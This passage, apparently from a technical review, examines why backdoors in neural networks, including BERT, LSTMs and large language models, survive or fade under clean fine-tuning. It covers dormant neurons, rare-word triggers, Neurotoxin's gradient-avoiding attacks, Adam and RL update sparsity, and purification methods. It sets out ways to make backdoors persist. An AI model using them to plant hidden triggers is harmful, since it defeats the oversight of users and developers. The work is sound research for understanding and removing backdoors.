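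They looked for dormant neurons in the last feed-forward layer of two current models, Qwen3.6-27B and Nemotron-Terminal-8B. In each model they found a group of 128 neurons that they could switch off with very little effect. In the smaller model, this group is about 1% of the layer's more than 12,000 neurons. They measured the effect on next-token probabilities with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and the average was below 0.001. By Pinsker's inequality, this means that no set of tokens gained or lost more than about 2 percentage points of probability on average.

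Large language models therefore have neurons that contribute little to the output on ordinary text, but this does not establish that fine-tuning would leave them unchanged. A neuron with a very small outgoing weight has little effect on the output even when it is highly active, yet the gradient for that weight, $\delta a$, can still be large. The measurement also does not show whether a backdoor learned from triggered examples would be stored in these neurons.

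### Backdoors in neurons that clean inputs use

Liu and colleagues showed that a backdoor can work without neurons that activate only on triggered inputs. They trained new versions of their three networks in which the backdoor and the clean behavior shared neurons. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs, and the rest handled both. A shared ReLU neuron can still distinguish triggered inputs by how strongly it responds. A trigger can also work by turning off neurons that clean inputs turn on.

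Pruning was no longer a useful defense against these backdoors. In the face network, clean accuracy had dropped below 23% by the time the attack success rate (ASR) began to fall. Reducing the speech backdoor's ASR to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the original version.

If a backdoor survives fine-tuning because its neurons stay silent on clean inputs, the shared versions should be less persistent. For traffic signs, persistence was 47% for the shared version and 93% for the original. For speech, the shared version was more persistent, at 67% compared with 56%. Fine-tuning reduced both face backdoors to zero. The prediction held in one task out of three, but the paper gives only one figure for each condition, so the speech difference could be due to variation between training runs.

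Wu and Wang's results also suggest that neuron activity doesn't fully show where a backdoor is. They put six backdoors into ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, and gave each defense 500 clean images. Their own method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, deletes neurons from any layer if they are sensitive to the kind of weight changes described above. Against a trigger made of random noise blended into the image, it removed 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons and reduced ASR from 100% to 0.5%. Fine-Pruning, which selects neurons in the last convolutional layer by their low activity, left ASR at 65%.

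That comparison changes both how neurons are chosen and which layers can be pruned, so it cannot separate their effects. The choice of layer does matter. In a small digit classifier, deleting two neurons from the second layer lowered ASR to 0.4%, while deleting 150 from a later layer left it at 4.4% and reduced clean accuracy more.

Fine-tuning alone also worked well in Wu and Wang's tests. At a learning rate of 0.01, it reduced the attack success rate of five of the six backdoors from above 92% to below 13%. The sixth, the noise backdoor, was still at 47%. Doubling the learning rate reduced it to 10% but lowered clean accuracy more. The learning rate has no effect on a neuron whose gradient is exactly zero, so the faster training must have changed other weights that the backdoor needed, or the backdoor neurons were not silent.

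A study of spiking neural networks gives only indirect support to the idea of shared neurons. Neurons in these networks accumulate input over time and fire when the total crosses a threshold. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors using clean-label poisoning, which adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. The trigger was a change in the timing of input events.

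They then pruned neurons from the layer before the output, starting with those that fired least on clean data, until clean accuracy had fallen by 4 percentage points. In three of six combinations of data set and network, the attack success rate did not change. In the other three it fell by an average of 12, 25 and 28 points, but the standard errors over three training runs were 11, 14 and 27 points.

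Riaño and colleagues infer that clean-label training puts the backdoor into neurons that the model also uses on clean inputs. They did not measure this overlap, and since they pruned only one layer, the backdoor could also have been in another. They suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuning after pruning would not remove the backdoor either. Liu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since fine-tuning completely removed their face backdoor and halved their traffic-sign backdoor, both of which were in neurons also used on clean inputs.

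Silence would protect a neuron less in these spiking networks anyway. The firing step has no useful slope, so training replaces it with a smooth curve when computing gradients. With the study's settings, a neuron whose accumulated input is zero still has 9% of its slope at the firing threshold, so its incoming weights can receive gradients even when it never fires.

### Hand-built and architectural backdoors

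Hand-built backdoors should survive fine-tuning if isolation from clean behavior is enough to protect them. An attacker makes one by directly editing the weights of a trained network, using neurons that can be changed without harming its normal performance. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) compared this method with BadNets-style training on triggered examples. They fine-tuned backdoored 11-layer image classifiers for German traffic signs on a smaller set of Belgian signs.

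The hand-built backdoors disappeared after one epoch (a single pass through the training data), while the BadNets backdoors faded slowly over many epochs. Being unimportant to clean behavior was evidently not enough to protect the hand-built ones.

One possible reason is that a hand-built backdoor relies on weights set for the exact outputs of earlier layers. In the example above, the neuron stopped responding to the trigger when one of its inputs fell from 1 to 0.3. Training on many triggered examples might produce a detector with a wider margin, or several detectors. Bober-Irizar and colleagues did not test this or measure whether the edited neurons were silent on clean images.

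The hand-built backdoors may also have been weaker from the start. In a separate test on photographs of everyday objects and animals, the trigger reduced accuracy from 81% to 10% in the best BadNets model, but only from 77% to 20% in the best hand-built one.

The same study included backdoors built into the network's architecture as fixed operations that link the input image to a later layer. These operations have no trainable weights, so gradient updates can't change them. The backdoors survived both the Belgian fine-tuning and a full reset, in which the team set all the network's weights to random values and retrained it on photographs of faces. Neither BadNets nor hand-built backdoors survived the reset.

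Even a fixed backdoor can fail if clean inputs sometimes set it off, because the trainable weights around it can learn to cancel its effect. The team saw signs of this when they searched automatically for architectures with backdoors. A few epochs of fine-tuning removed all the backdoors they found, except those with triggers outside the range of the real data, such as negative pixel values in a data set where all pixels were positive.

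## Rare trigger words and weights that later training barely moves

Few neurons in a language model are silent on all ordinary text, but some of its other weights play no part in reading most texts. A language model's first layer is a table, the input embedding, with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To read a text, the model looks up the row for each token and passes those rows on to the next layer. The gradient for the row of token $t$ is therefore a sum over the places where that token occurs:

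$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_t} = \sum_{i:\,x_i = t} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}$$

Here $E_t$ is the row, $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $e_i$ is the vector that enters the network there. If token $t$ never occurs in the fine-tuning data, the sum is empty and the gradient is zero, so clean fine-tuning leaves the trigger's row unchanged, apart from weight decay. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (2021) relies on the related fact that changing only the trigger word's row has no effect on text without that word.

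Fine-tuning on clean text leaves an unusual trigger word's embedding nearly unchanged only if the word is a single token. If the tokenizer splits it into several tokens that also occur in ordinary words, clean text updates the embeddings of those tokens.

Some models that generate text, including GPT-2, are an exception because they use the same table of token vectors for input and output, which is called tying the embeddings. At the output, a token's score is the inner product of its vector with the network's final hidden state $h$. If the token is never the correct next token, the output side contributes a gradient of $p\,h$ to its vector at each position, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. This probability is tiny for a rare word but never exactly zero, so the trigger's row gets a gradient even from text that doesn't contain it.

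### Rare-word triggers in BERT

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, tested rare-word triggers in BERT, a 2018 language model that people often fine-tune to classify text. A BERT classifier outputs labels instead of words, so the exception for tied embeddings does not apply. The triggers were five two-letter strings, such as "cf" and "bb", that each occur fewer than 5,000 times in a large collection of books. The team expected the triggers' embedding rows to get almost no gradient.

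Researchers put backdoors into BERT and then fine-tuned all its weights on clean data for three passes, using the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.00002. They measured the label flip rate, which is the attack success rate (ASR) on inputs that do not already belong to the target class. When the backdoor training and the clean fine-tuning used the same film reviews, the ASR after fine-tuning was 100%, compared with 4% for a model without a backdoor.

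The same rare words did much worse in spam detection, so a rare trigger did not guarantee a working backdoor. One version of the backdoor flipped only 0.4% of spam emails, no more than a clean model, and a stronger version flipped 58%. These figures were all measured after fine-tuning, so the backdoors may have been weak from the start.

Kurita and colleagues then varied the clean fine-tuning settings for the strongest version of the film-review backdoor. Adding a little weight decay left the ASR at 100%, and reducing the batch size from 32 to 8 left it at 99.7%. But raising the learning rate to 0.00005 lowered it to 65%. A zero gradient gives a zero step at any learning rate, so if the triggers were absent from the reviews, their embedding rows were the same after both runs, and the 35-point drop must have come from changes elsewhere in the network.

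### Why the embedding row is not enough

An embedding row affects the output only through later layers, and clean fine-tuning changes those layers. Similarly, in the earlier three-weight model, the trigger's feature weight stayed fixed while the head that multiplied it changed.

Kurita and colleagues measured how much the rows contribute by changing only the trigger words' rows in BERT to resemble those of positive words. After fine-tuning at the higher learning rate with small batches, the ASR was 30% to 39%, compared with 50% to 63% for the full method, which also trained the later layers, and 6% for unmodified BERT. The rows alone probably had some effect because fine-tuning on clean reviews taught the later layers to turn positive words into a positive label, which supplied the missing part of the backdoor.

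The full method also trained the later layers so that the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss would not point in opposite directions. According to the tangent-kernel formula, this should make the backdoor fade more slowly, at least at first. Without any special treatment of the rows, reducing this conflict raised the ASR from 40% to 51% when the attacker had the same reviews as the user, and from 10% to 30% with one substitute data set. But it lowered the ASR from 26% to 14% and from 15% to 10% with two other substitutes. The formula describes only one small step, and the gradients may have come into conflict later in the run.

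A backdoor may survive even if fine-tuning changes the trigger's embedding rows. When the team used the names of five technology companies as triggers, the attack success rate was still 100% at the lower learning rate. BERT probably splits a name like Atlassian into several pieces that occur in other words, so training on clean reviews could have changed the rows for those pieces.

### Which layers lose the backdoor

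In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) looked for the layers in which fine-tuning weakens a backdoor. They trained a backdoor into every layer of BERT, fine-tuned the model on clean film reviews, and applied the classifier to the output of each layer. The trigger still worked in the lower layers and weakened only in the top few.

Li and colleagues also compared BERT's representations of texts that were identical except that some contained a trigger and others a different unfamiliar token. With one of Kurita and colleagues' backdoors, the representation that BERT uses for classification differed only in the higher layers. Li and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly changes the top layers, and that older backdoors are easy to remove because they are in those layers.

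They inferred this from the layers' outputs and did not measure how far the weights had moved. A top layer's output depends on every layer below it, so small changes throughout the network could also add up to a visible effect near the top.

The learning rate made a large difference here too. At 0.00002, every backdoor they tested still worked after fine-tuning. The older ones began to fade at 0.00005, and their ASR fell below 50% at 0.00007. The results at 0.0001 were:

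| Backdoor in BERT | ASR after fine-tuning on film reviews | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary training on triggered examples | 12% | 90.4% |
| Training that reduces gradient conflict | 18% | 91.0% |
| Training in every layer | 57% | 89.5% |

The higher learning rate nearly removed the two older backdoors, and the model still classified about 90% of clean reviews correctly. The backdoor trained into every layer survived better, as we would expect if fine-tuning disturbs the lower layers less. But it also had more copies than the others, so its advantage could come from redundancy instead of depth. On one spam data set, with a learning rate of 0.00005, it had no advantage, with an attack success rate of 81% compared with 82% and 85% for the older backdoors.

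### Weights with small gradients in federated learning

Choosing rare trigger words or lower layers is an indirect way to find weights that clean training moves little, but looking at the gradient is more direct. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) built on earlier findings that most of the norm (length) of a typical gradient comes from a small share of its coordinates, each corresponding to one weight. If backdoors disappear because clean updates overwrite them, a backdoor stored in the other weights should last longer.

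They tested this in simulated federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. An attacker controlled one device for a limited number of rounds, and training then continued on clean updates only. The lifespan of a backdoor was the number of rounds until its ASR fell below 50%. (For tasks with two classes, where guessing already gives 50%, they used a higher threshold.)

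The main test used an LSTM, an older kind of language model, that predicted the next word in Reddit comments. The backdoors made it complete sentences about nationalities, skin colors or roads with insults. The table shows how long the backdoors lasted when the attacker's updates avoided the weights with the largest gradients on clean data.

| Share of weights avoided | Nationalities | Skin colors | Roads |
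|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 rounds | 78 rounds | 124 rounds |
| 1% | 131 | 120 | 302 |
| 5% | 197 | 123 | 235 |
| 15% | 132 | 22 | 51 |
| 45% | 6 | 1 | 16 |

Avoiding 1% of the weights made the backdoors last 1.5 to 3 times as long. The study had no control that avoided a random 1%, but avoiding so few weights at random would probably have made little difference. Avoiding too many weights shortened the backdoors' lifespans, which Zhang and colleagues say is because the backdoor is harder to learn with the weights that remain. Accuracy on clean comments changed by less than half a percentage point while the attacker was inserting the backdoors, with or without the restriction.

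A test with random noise supports this explanation. Noise affects all weights equally, including those that clean updates leave alone, so it should do more harm to a backdoor that depends on those weights. When the server added a little noise to every weight, the lifespan of an ordinary backdoor fell from 17 rounds to 13, and that of the restricted one fell from 70 to 41.

The benefit varied between tasks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the backdoor's lifespan rose from 116 rounds to 279. The restriction made little difference on film reviews or in GPT-2. Ordinary backdoors already lasted much longer in GPT-2 than in the LSTM, so avoiding large clean gradients cannot be the only way to make a backdoor last.

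Besides changing where the backdoor was stored, the restriction reduced the largest curvature of the backdoor loss on CIFAR-10 from 899 to 210, so the same small change to the weights would damage the backdoor less. The backdoor may therefore have lasted longer because clean training moved its weights less, because it could tolerate more movement, or both.

### Small gradients under Adam

The devices in the Neurotoxin experiments used stochastic gradient descent, in which a weight with a small gradient takes a small step. Adam, as described earlier, largely removes that relationship. For each weight, it keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and takes a step of

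$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, usually 0.00000001. (Adam also corrects both averages for the fact that they start at zero.) A weight whose gradient is always 1 moves by $\eta$ at each step, and one whose gradient is always 0.000001 still moves by 0.99$\eta$. Only a gradient that has always been zero gives no step.

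This makes tied embeddings more important than you would expect from their tiny gradients. If the gradient for a trigger's row is steadily around 0.0000001, Adam still takes a step of about 0.91$\eta$. Much smaller gradients lose most of their effect because $\varepsilon$ then dominates the denominator. The movement may not harm the backdoor, since the rows of all absent words get gradients from the same hidden states and so tend to drift together.

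The embedding of a word that occurs only once can also move a long way. With the usual settings, a single gradient late in a long run moves a weight by about 32$\eta$ in total, because $m$ takes many steps to fade. The size of the gradient doesn't matter as long as it is well above $\varepsilon$. At a learning rate of 0.00002, each weight in the row moves by about 0.0006. So a trigger that is rare in the clean data has much less protection than one that is absent.

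When a weight's gradients are small, their sign often varies from example to example, and that does limit movement under Adam. If a weight's gradient has a constant size but a random sign, its steps mostly cancel, and after 10,000 steps it has typically moved about 100$\eta$, compared with 10,000$\eta$ if the sign is constant. To predict how far Adam will move a backdoor's weights, we need to know how consistent their gradients on clean data are, as well as how large.

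Kurita and colleagues replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent in one run, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Adam at the same learning rate had also left it at 100%, so the comparison gives little evidence about how the optimizers differ.

### Reinforcement learning and sparse updates

More recent work seemed to show that reinforcement learning leaves most of a language model's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

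In one study, the training data affected how many weights changed more than the type of training did. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had generated itself left about 91% of the weights unchanged. Preference training, which teaches a model to favor one of two answers, left only about 7% unchanged when the data were unlike the model's own outputs. This fits the view that a model changes less when it already gives high probability to the training data.

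The count depends on what "unchanged" means. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight of 0.0001 could change by 9% and still count as unchanged. These models store weights in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant decimal digits but represents small weights in finer steps. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) accounted for this precision and still found that reinforcement learning left more weights unchanged (36% to 92%) than SFT did (at most about 19%).

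*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) showed that weights can stay unchanged even when their gradients are nonzero. In five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, about 99% of the weights got a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, but about 99% of the stored bfloat16 values stayed the same because Adam's steps were too small to show after rounding. To change the rounded value of a weight, a step must be roughly 1/256 of the weight's size, or about 0.00004 for a weight of 0.01. At the paper's learning rate of 0.000003, that takes about 13 full steps in the same direction.

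The steps still add up, because training normally keeps a more precise copy of the weights. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the sparsity disappears when all of training uses 32-bit precision. A backdoor weight that looks unchanged may therefore be moving slowly toward the next rounded value.

*Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) gives a newer explanation that again involves gradients. It uses the diagonal Fisher, which measures how sensitive the model's probabilities for its own answers are to each weight. The paper proves that a weight's expected gradient is at most the square root of its Fisher value times a factor that depends on the training method and data. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, the 1% with the highest Fisher values included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients.

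A weight that matters only when the trigger is present would have a Fisher value near zero on clean prompts, so by this result its expected gradient should be small in both reinforcement learning and SFT. This protection is limited because the other factor in the bound can be very large when SFT teaches answers the model would rarely give. The result also limits only the gradient, not the step Adam takes from it.

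None of this shows that reinforcement learning leaves a backdoor's weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues found changed weights in nearly every weight matrix, so the inputs to a backdoor's weights can change even if those weights do not. If a backdoor uses many weights, training is also unlikely to leave them all unchanged by chance. For example, if training changes a random 20% of the weights and the backdoor uses 50, the chance that none of those 50 change is $0.8^{50}$, or about 1 in 70,000. The real changes are not random, so the overlap could be much smaller or much larger than chance would predict.

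The earlier finding that reinforcement learning did not reliably lower a backdoor's remaining ASR in language-model agents also leaves the question open, because the training may have missed the backdoor's weights or changed them too little to matter. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could record which weights change when they insert a backdoor and which change during later clean training, then restore only the weights that changed both times to their values from just before the clean training. If changes to those weights weakened the backdoor, the ASR should recover.

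## Image backdoors whose features are separate from, or mixed with, clean features

Silent neurons and rare words protect a backdoor by keeping gradients from clean data away from certain weights. The more general separate-features explanation predicts that a backdoor will survive if triggered images have very different features (the numbers a network computes to represent an input) from clean ones, and fade if the features overlap. Experiments on image classifiers only partly support this, and separate features have sometimes made a backdoor easier to remove.

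### Measuring separation

Researchers usually look at the last hidden layer. The output layer multiplies that layer's features, $\phi(x)$, by a set of weights to get a score for each class. A simple measure of separation is the distance between the average features of triggered and clean inputs. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) starts from images that the model classifies correctly, adds the trigger to each, and computes

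$$\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}$$

where each $\mu$ is an average feature vector at a chosen layer. Scaled to a length of 1, this difference gives the direction in which the trigger shifts the features. The unscaled length gives the distance, but it means little without the spread. A distance of 2 is large if the features vary by 0.5 around each average, and small if they vary by 5.

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the trigger from the features, takes the spread into account. If it is nearly always right on new inputs, a flat boundary separates the features of triggered inputs from those of clean ones, as it did for Anthropic's sleeper agents.

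Another measure is the angle between the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss. It relates more directly to fine-tuning because it compares the changes that training on each task would make to the weights.

These measures can conflict. In the two-weight model, the clean input was (1, 0) and the triggered input was (1, 1). A boundary at $x_2 = 0.5$ separates them perfectly, but the gradients of their outputs are only 45 degrees apart, so training on one input changes the output on the other. The same can happen in the output layer of a deep network, which contributes the inner product $\phi(x) \cdot \phi(x^*)$ to the tangent kernel for a class score. This inner product can be large even when the two groups of features are easy to separate.

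### Gradient angles in image backdoors

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues studied 14 kinds of image backdoor in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (2024). They argued that networks learn most backdoors nearly orthogonally (perpendicular) to the clean task. They measured the angle between the whole network's average gradient on 1,024 clean images and its average gradient on 1,024 triggered ones.

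They also measured linearity by picking the 3% of neurons most activated by inputs containing the trigger, adding noise to the inputs of each layer in this group, and checking how well a linear fit predicted the changes in the layer's outputs. They expected backdoors with high linearity to have more separate features, and most of the backdoors scored above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. However, linearity describes how a backdoor computes its result and does not directly measure its distance from clean features.

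Their main theorem concerns a network that learns the backdoor first, reaching weights $\theta_b$, and then trains on clean data until it reaches $\theta_c$. If the weights do not move too far, the triggered output after clean training is approximately

$$f(x_b;\theta_c) \approx f(x_b;\theta_b) + \nabla_\theta f(x_b;\theta_b)\cdot(\theta_c-\theta_b)$$

If the gradient is perpendicular to the total change in the weights, the last term is zero and the output stays the same. The theorem assumes this condition and does not show that real backdoors meet it. The measured angle compares two average loss gradients at one moment in training, so it does not quite test the condition either.

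Another theorem allows some overlap between backdoor and clean features. It gives an upper bound on the backdoor loss after clean training. The bound grows with the tangent kernel between clean and triggered inputs and with the errors on clean data, so small overlap guarantees a low backdoor loss as long as the approximation holds. Zhang and colleagues also infer that large overlap weakens a backdoor, but the theorem doesn't establish this, because the actual loss can be far below the bound.

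They tested persistence with BadNets, which uses a small patch as its trigger. They trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images for 10 epochs and then on clean images alone for 100 epochs. During the clean phase, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100%, and the angle went from 71 to 73 degrees. Small clean errors cannot explain this result, because the network still misclassified 27% of clean images when the clean phase began. They tested only this backdoor, so we don't know whether one with a smaller angle would have faded.

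### Does the angle predict removal?

The team counted an angle of about 70 degrees as orthogonal. After ordinary training on mixed data, seven of the 13 backdoors with reported angles met this threshold, and an eighth missed it by less than a tenth of a degree. The five that clearly missed it were Composite, Reflection, two kinds of photo filter, and WaNet, which warps the image slightly.

They then tried to remove the backdoors. The table shows some results for Fine-Pruning, which combines pruning with clean fine-tuning, and for NAD, which trains the network to imitate the internal attention patterns of a cleaner copy. Before either treatment, every backdoor in the table had an ASR of at least 94%.

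| Backdoor | Trigger | Gradient angle | ASR after Fine-Pruning | ASR after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 79° | 2% | 1% |
| Lira | Faint noise | 73° | 60% | 100% |
| SIG | Faint stripes | 72° | 79% | 96% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 65° | 2% | 1% |
| Instagram | Photo filter | 62° | 1% | 2% |
| Reflection | Blended reflection | 61° | 100% | 99% |
| Composite | Mixture of ordinary features | 43° | 91% | 94% |

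Zhang and colleagues expected these methods to work best on backdoors with large angles, because the parts of a network that serve only the backdoor are easier to find and remove. This is compatible with their theorem, since ordinary training might leave a separate backdoor intact while a method that targets it can remove it.

The two backdoors with the smallest angles resisted removal, but so did Lira and SIG, which count as orthogonal. WaNet and the Instagram filter had smaller angles than Lira and SIG but were easy to remove. Across all 13 backdoors, the rank correlation between the angle and the remaining ASR is only −0.17 for Fine-Pruning and −0.26 for NAD, where −1 would be a perfect match with the hypothesis. The hypothesis fit the results on German traffic signs better. There, the four kinds of backdoor with the smallest angles all kept an ASR of about 60% or more, though those angles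 came from the CIFAR-10 models.

The team also changed the angle deliberately. A patch backdoor that worked on images of every class had an angle of 79 degrees, and three versions that worked on images of only one class had angles of 47 to 50 degrees. Fine-Pruning left an ASR of 1% for the general backdoor and 7%, 9% and 50% for the single-class versions. Reducing the angle made removal harder, but the angle was a poor predictor of how much harder, since the version with the smallest angle kept an ASR of 9% while another kept 50%.

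The angle depends on the network as well as the trigger. For BadNets, it was 79 degrees in the standard ResNet-18, 60 degrees in a five-layer network, and 47 degrees in a ResNet-18 with a smoother activation function. The backdoor worked at least 99% of the time in all three.

### What an angle below 90 degrees implies

An angle of 70 degrees has a cosine of 0.34, whereas two random directions in a space with 11 million dimensions (roughly the number of weights in a ResNet-18) typically have a cosine of about 0.0003. By this standard, 70 degrees is far from perpendicular, and all 13 backdoors shared a lot with the clean task. Peinemann and colleagues use the fact that random directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular to choose triggers that have little in common with clean inputs.

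The direction of this overlap also matters. One small gradient step on the clean loss $L_c$ changes the backdoor loss $L_b$ by about

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\,\|\nabla L_b\|\,\|\nabla L_c\|\cos\theta$$

Every reported angle was below 90 degrees, so every cosine was positive, and a small step of clean training would have strengthened each backdoor by lowering its loss. If the gradients were equally long, the step would have strengthened Composite the most, because its angle was the smallest. This may partly explain why Composite survived the fine-tuning in Fine-Pruning, although the formula covers only one step.

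### Retraining only the output layer

In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) looked at features instead of gradients. They put four kinds of backdoor into ResNet-18 classifiers and varied the poisoning rate, the share of training images that contain the trigger. They then either fine-tuned all the weights on clean CIFAR-10 images or froze the features and retrained only the output layer.

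| Backdoor | 10% poisoned: ASR after retraining the output layer | 1% poisoned: ASR before | 1% poisoned: ASR after retraining the output layer | 1% poisoned: ASR after fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Below 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | Below 5% | 98% | 99% | 82% |
| SSBA | Below 5% | 80% | 82% | 30% |
| Label-Consistent | Below 5% | 99% | 100% | 95% |

Retraining the output layer nearly eliminated every backdoor at a poisoning rate of 10% and reduced clean accuracy by no more than 2.5 points, but it had no useful effect at a poisoning rate of 1%.

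To find out why, Min and colleagues plotted the features of the Blended backdoor, whose trigger is a pattern laid over the whole image. They used t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions. At 10% poisoning, the triggered images formed their own cluster. At 1%, they were mixed with clean images of the target class, the class the backdoor makes the model choose.

Backdoors with separate features were therefore easy to remove, the opposite of the simple prediction. The only evidence that the features were separate comes from t-SNE plots of one backdoor, and t-SNE can distort distances. Changing the poisoning rate also changes more than the features, since a model trained at 10% has seen ten times as many triggered images as one trained at 1%.

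The results for BadNets are also hard to reconcile. At 10% poisoning, Min and colleagues removed it by fine-tuning all the weights, yet it survived 100 epochs of clean training in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. One difference is that Min's models had finished training before the clean phase, while Zhang's had trained for only 10 epochs. Neither team tested whether this explains the different results.

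### Why separate features can be easier to disconnect

Separation can protect a trigger's features without protecting the backdoor, as a small example shows. Suppose the last hidden layer has three features, which are (1, 0, 0) for dogs and (0, 1, 0) for airplanes. The output layer should score dogs at −1 and airplanes at +1, so its first two weights must be −1 and 1. The clean data do not determine its third weight, $c$.

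If the features are mixed, the trigger makes a dog image's features resemble an airplane's. For example, it might change them to (0.1, 0.9, 0). The score is then −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, which means "airplane". Every output layer that fits the clean data gives this score, so retraining that layer cannot remove the backdoor.

If the features are separate, the triggered dog might have features (0.5, 0, 2), with the third feature responding only to the trigger. Its score is then −0.5 + 2$c$, so the model outputs "airplane" when $c$ = 1 and "dog" when $c$ = 0. Changing $c$ from 1 to 0 removes the output layer's link to the trigger without changing the clean scores.

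But clean training changes $c$, like the trigger weight in the two-weight model, only if some clean images partly activate the third feature. If a few dogs have features (1, 0, 0.2), the output layer can score all dogs at −1 only if $c$ is 0, so clean training will eventually remove the backdoor.

So a backdoor is easiest to disconnect when its features are distinct enough from clean features for the output layer to treat them differently, but still overlap enough for clean data to affect the output layer's link to them. If Min and colleagues retrained the output layer from its backdoored weights, as their description implies, clean images must have activated some of the trigger's features. This is plausible in a ResNet-18 because its last features are averages of ReLU outputs, so they are never negative. Any feature that two images both activate therefore adds to their inner product.

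Retraining only the output layer suppresses the backdoor without erasing it. The layers that detect the trigger are frozen, so restoring the old output weights would bring the backdoor back.

### Forcing the features to move

When backdoor and clean features are mixed, removing the backdoor requires changing the features themselves. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changes them, probably because these models already classified about 95% of clean images correctly and so produced only small errors.

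Min and colleagues made the errors larger by giving the output layer new random weights. The following figures are averages over all four backdoors at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%:

| Method | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 94.7% |
| Retrain the output layer only | 91% | 94.4% |
| Fine-tune all weights | 74% | 92.6% |
| Random output layer, then fine-tune all weights | 53% | 93.6% |
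| Random output layer, frozen, and fine-tune the rest | 15% | 91.8% |

With a frozen random output layer, the network has to change its features to classify anything correctly. These results support the prediction from Kumar and colleagues' linear analysis that a fresh output layer would disturb backdoor features. The effect was weaker on German traffic signs, where the last two methods left average ASRs of 67% and 44% in a wider set of tests.

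The team's final method, Feature Shift Tuning, also starts with a random output layer and trains all the weights, but it penalizes new output weights for resembling the old ones. Over 19 combinations of backdoor and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average ASR from 88% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.1%. One of the backdoors was designed to keep triggered features mixed with clean ones, and its ASR fell from 83% to 1.4%.

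In that model's feature plots, triggered images were mixed with the target class before Feature Shift Tuning, when the backdoor worked. After tuning, they formed a separate cluster and the backdoor stopped working.

### Similar tasks with the same or opposite labels

Research on ordinary tasks also suggests that more overlap doesn't always mean more forgetting. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) found that image classifiers forgot an earlier task most when the next task was moderately similar to it, and less when the two tasks were very similar or very different.

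A linear model can reproduce this pattern. Take two inputs of length 1, and let $c$ now stand for the cosine of the angle between them. The model has learned only the old input, where it outputs 1, so it outputs $c$ on the new input. If we then train it to output 1 on the new input, its output on the old input changes by $c(1-c)$. This change is zero when the inputs are perpendicular, because they share nothing, or identical, because there is no error to correct. It is largest when $c$ is 0.5.

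If the target for the new input is −1, the old output changes by $-c(1+c)$, and more overlap always does more damage:

| Cosine between the inputs | Change in old output, same target | Change in old output, opposite target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.9 | +0.09 | −1.71 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 |

Both cases can occur with a backdoor. A triggered dog that the model calls an airplane may share features with clean dogs, whose label contradicts the backdoor, or with clean airplanes, whose label agrees with it. Clean training on the dogs should weaken the backdoor, and clean training on the airplanes should preserve it. In the plots of the 1% models, the triggered images were mixed with the target class, where the labels agree. That may be why those backdoors survived despite the overlap. (A model that has already learned the clean task has smaller errors than in this example,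 so the changes would also be smaller.)

Similarity between the data sets can also differ from similarity inside the network. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, treat each task as a probability distribution over input-output pairs. They define the distance between two tasks as the largest difference between the two distributions in the average value of any function that ranges from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 for identical tasks and 1 for perfectly distinguishable ones.

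On Tang and colleagues' distance measure, adjusted for the share of triggered examples, BadNets scored 0.98 and Composite scored 1.00, both about as far from the clean task as possible. Yet BadNets had the largest gradient angle that Zhang and colleagues reported, at 79 degrees, and Composite had the smallest, at 43 degrees. An image that mixes two ordinary photographs is very unlike normal data, but a network may still process it with the weights it uses for normal images. Tang and colleagues use their distance to study how easily a defender can detect a backdoor, not whether clean training will make the model forget it.

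### Overlap as a forecast

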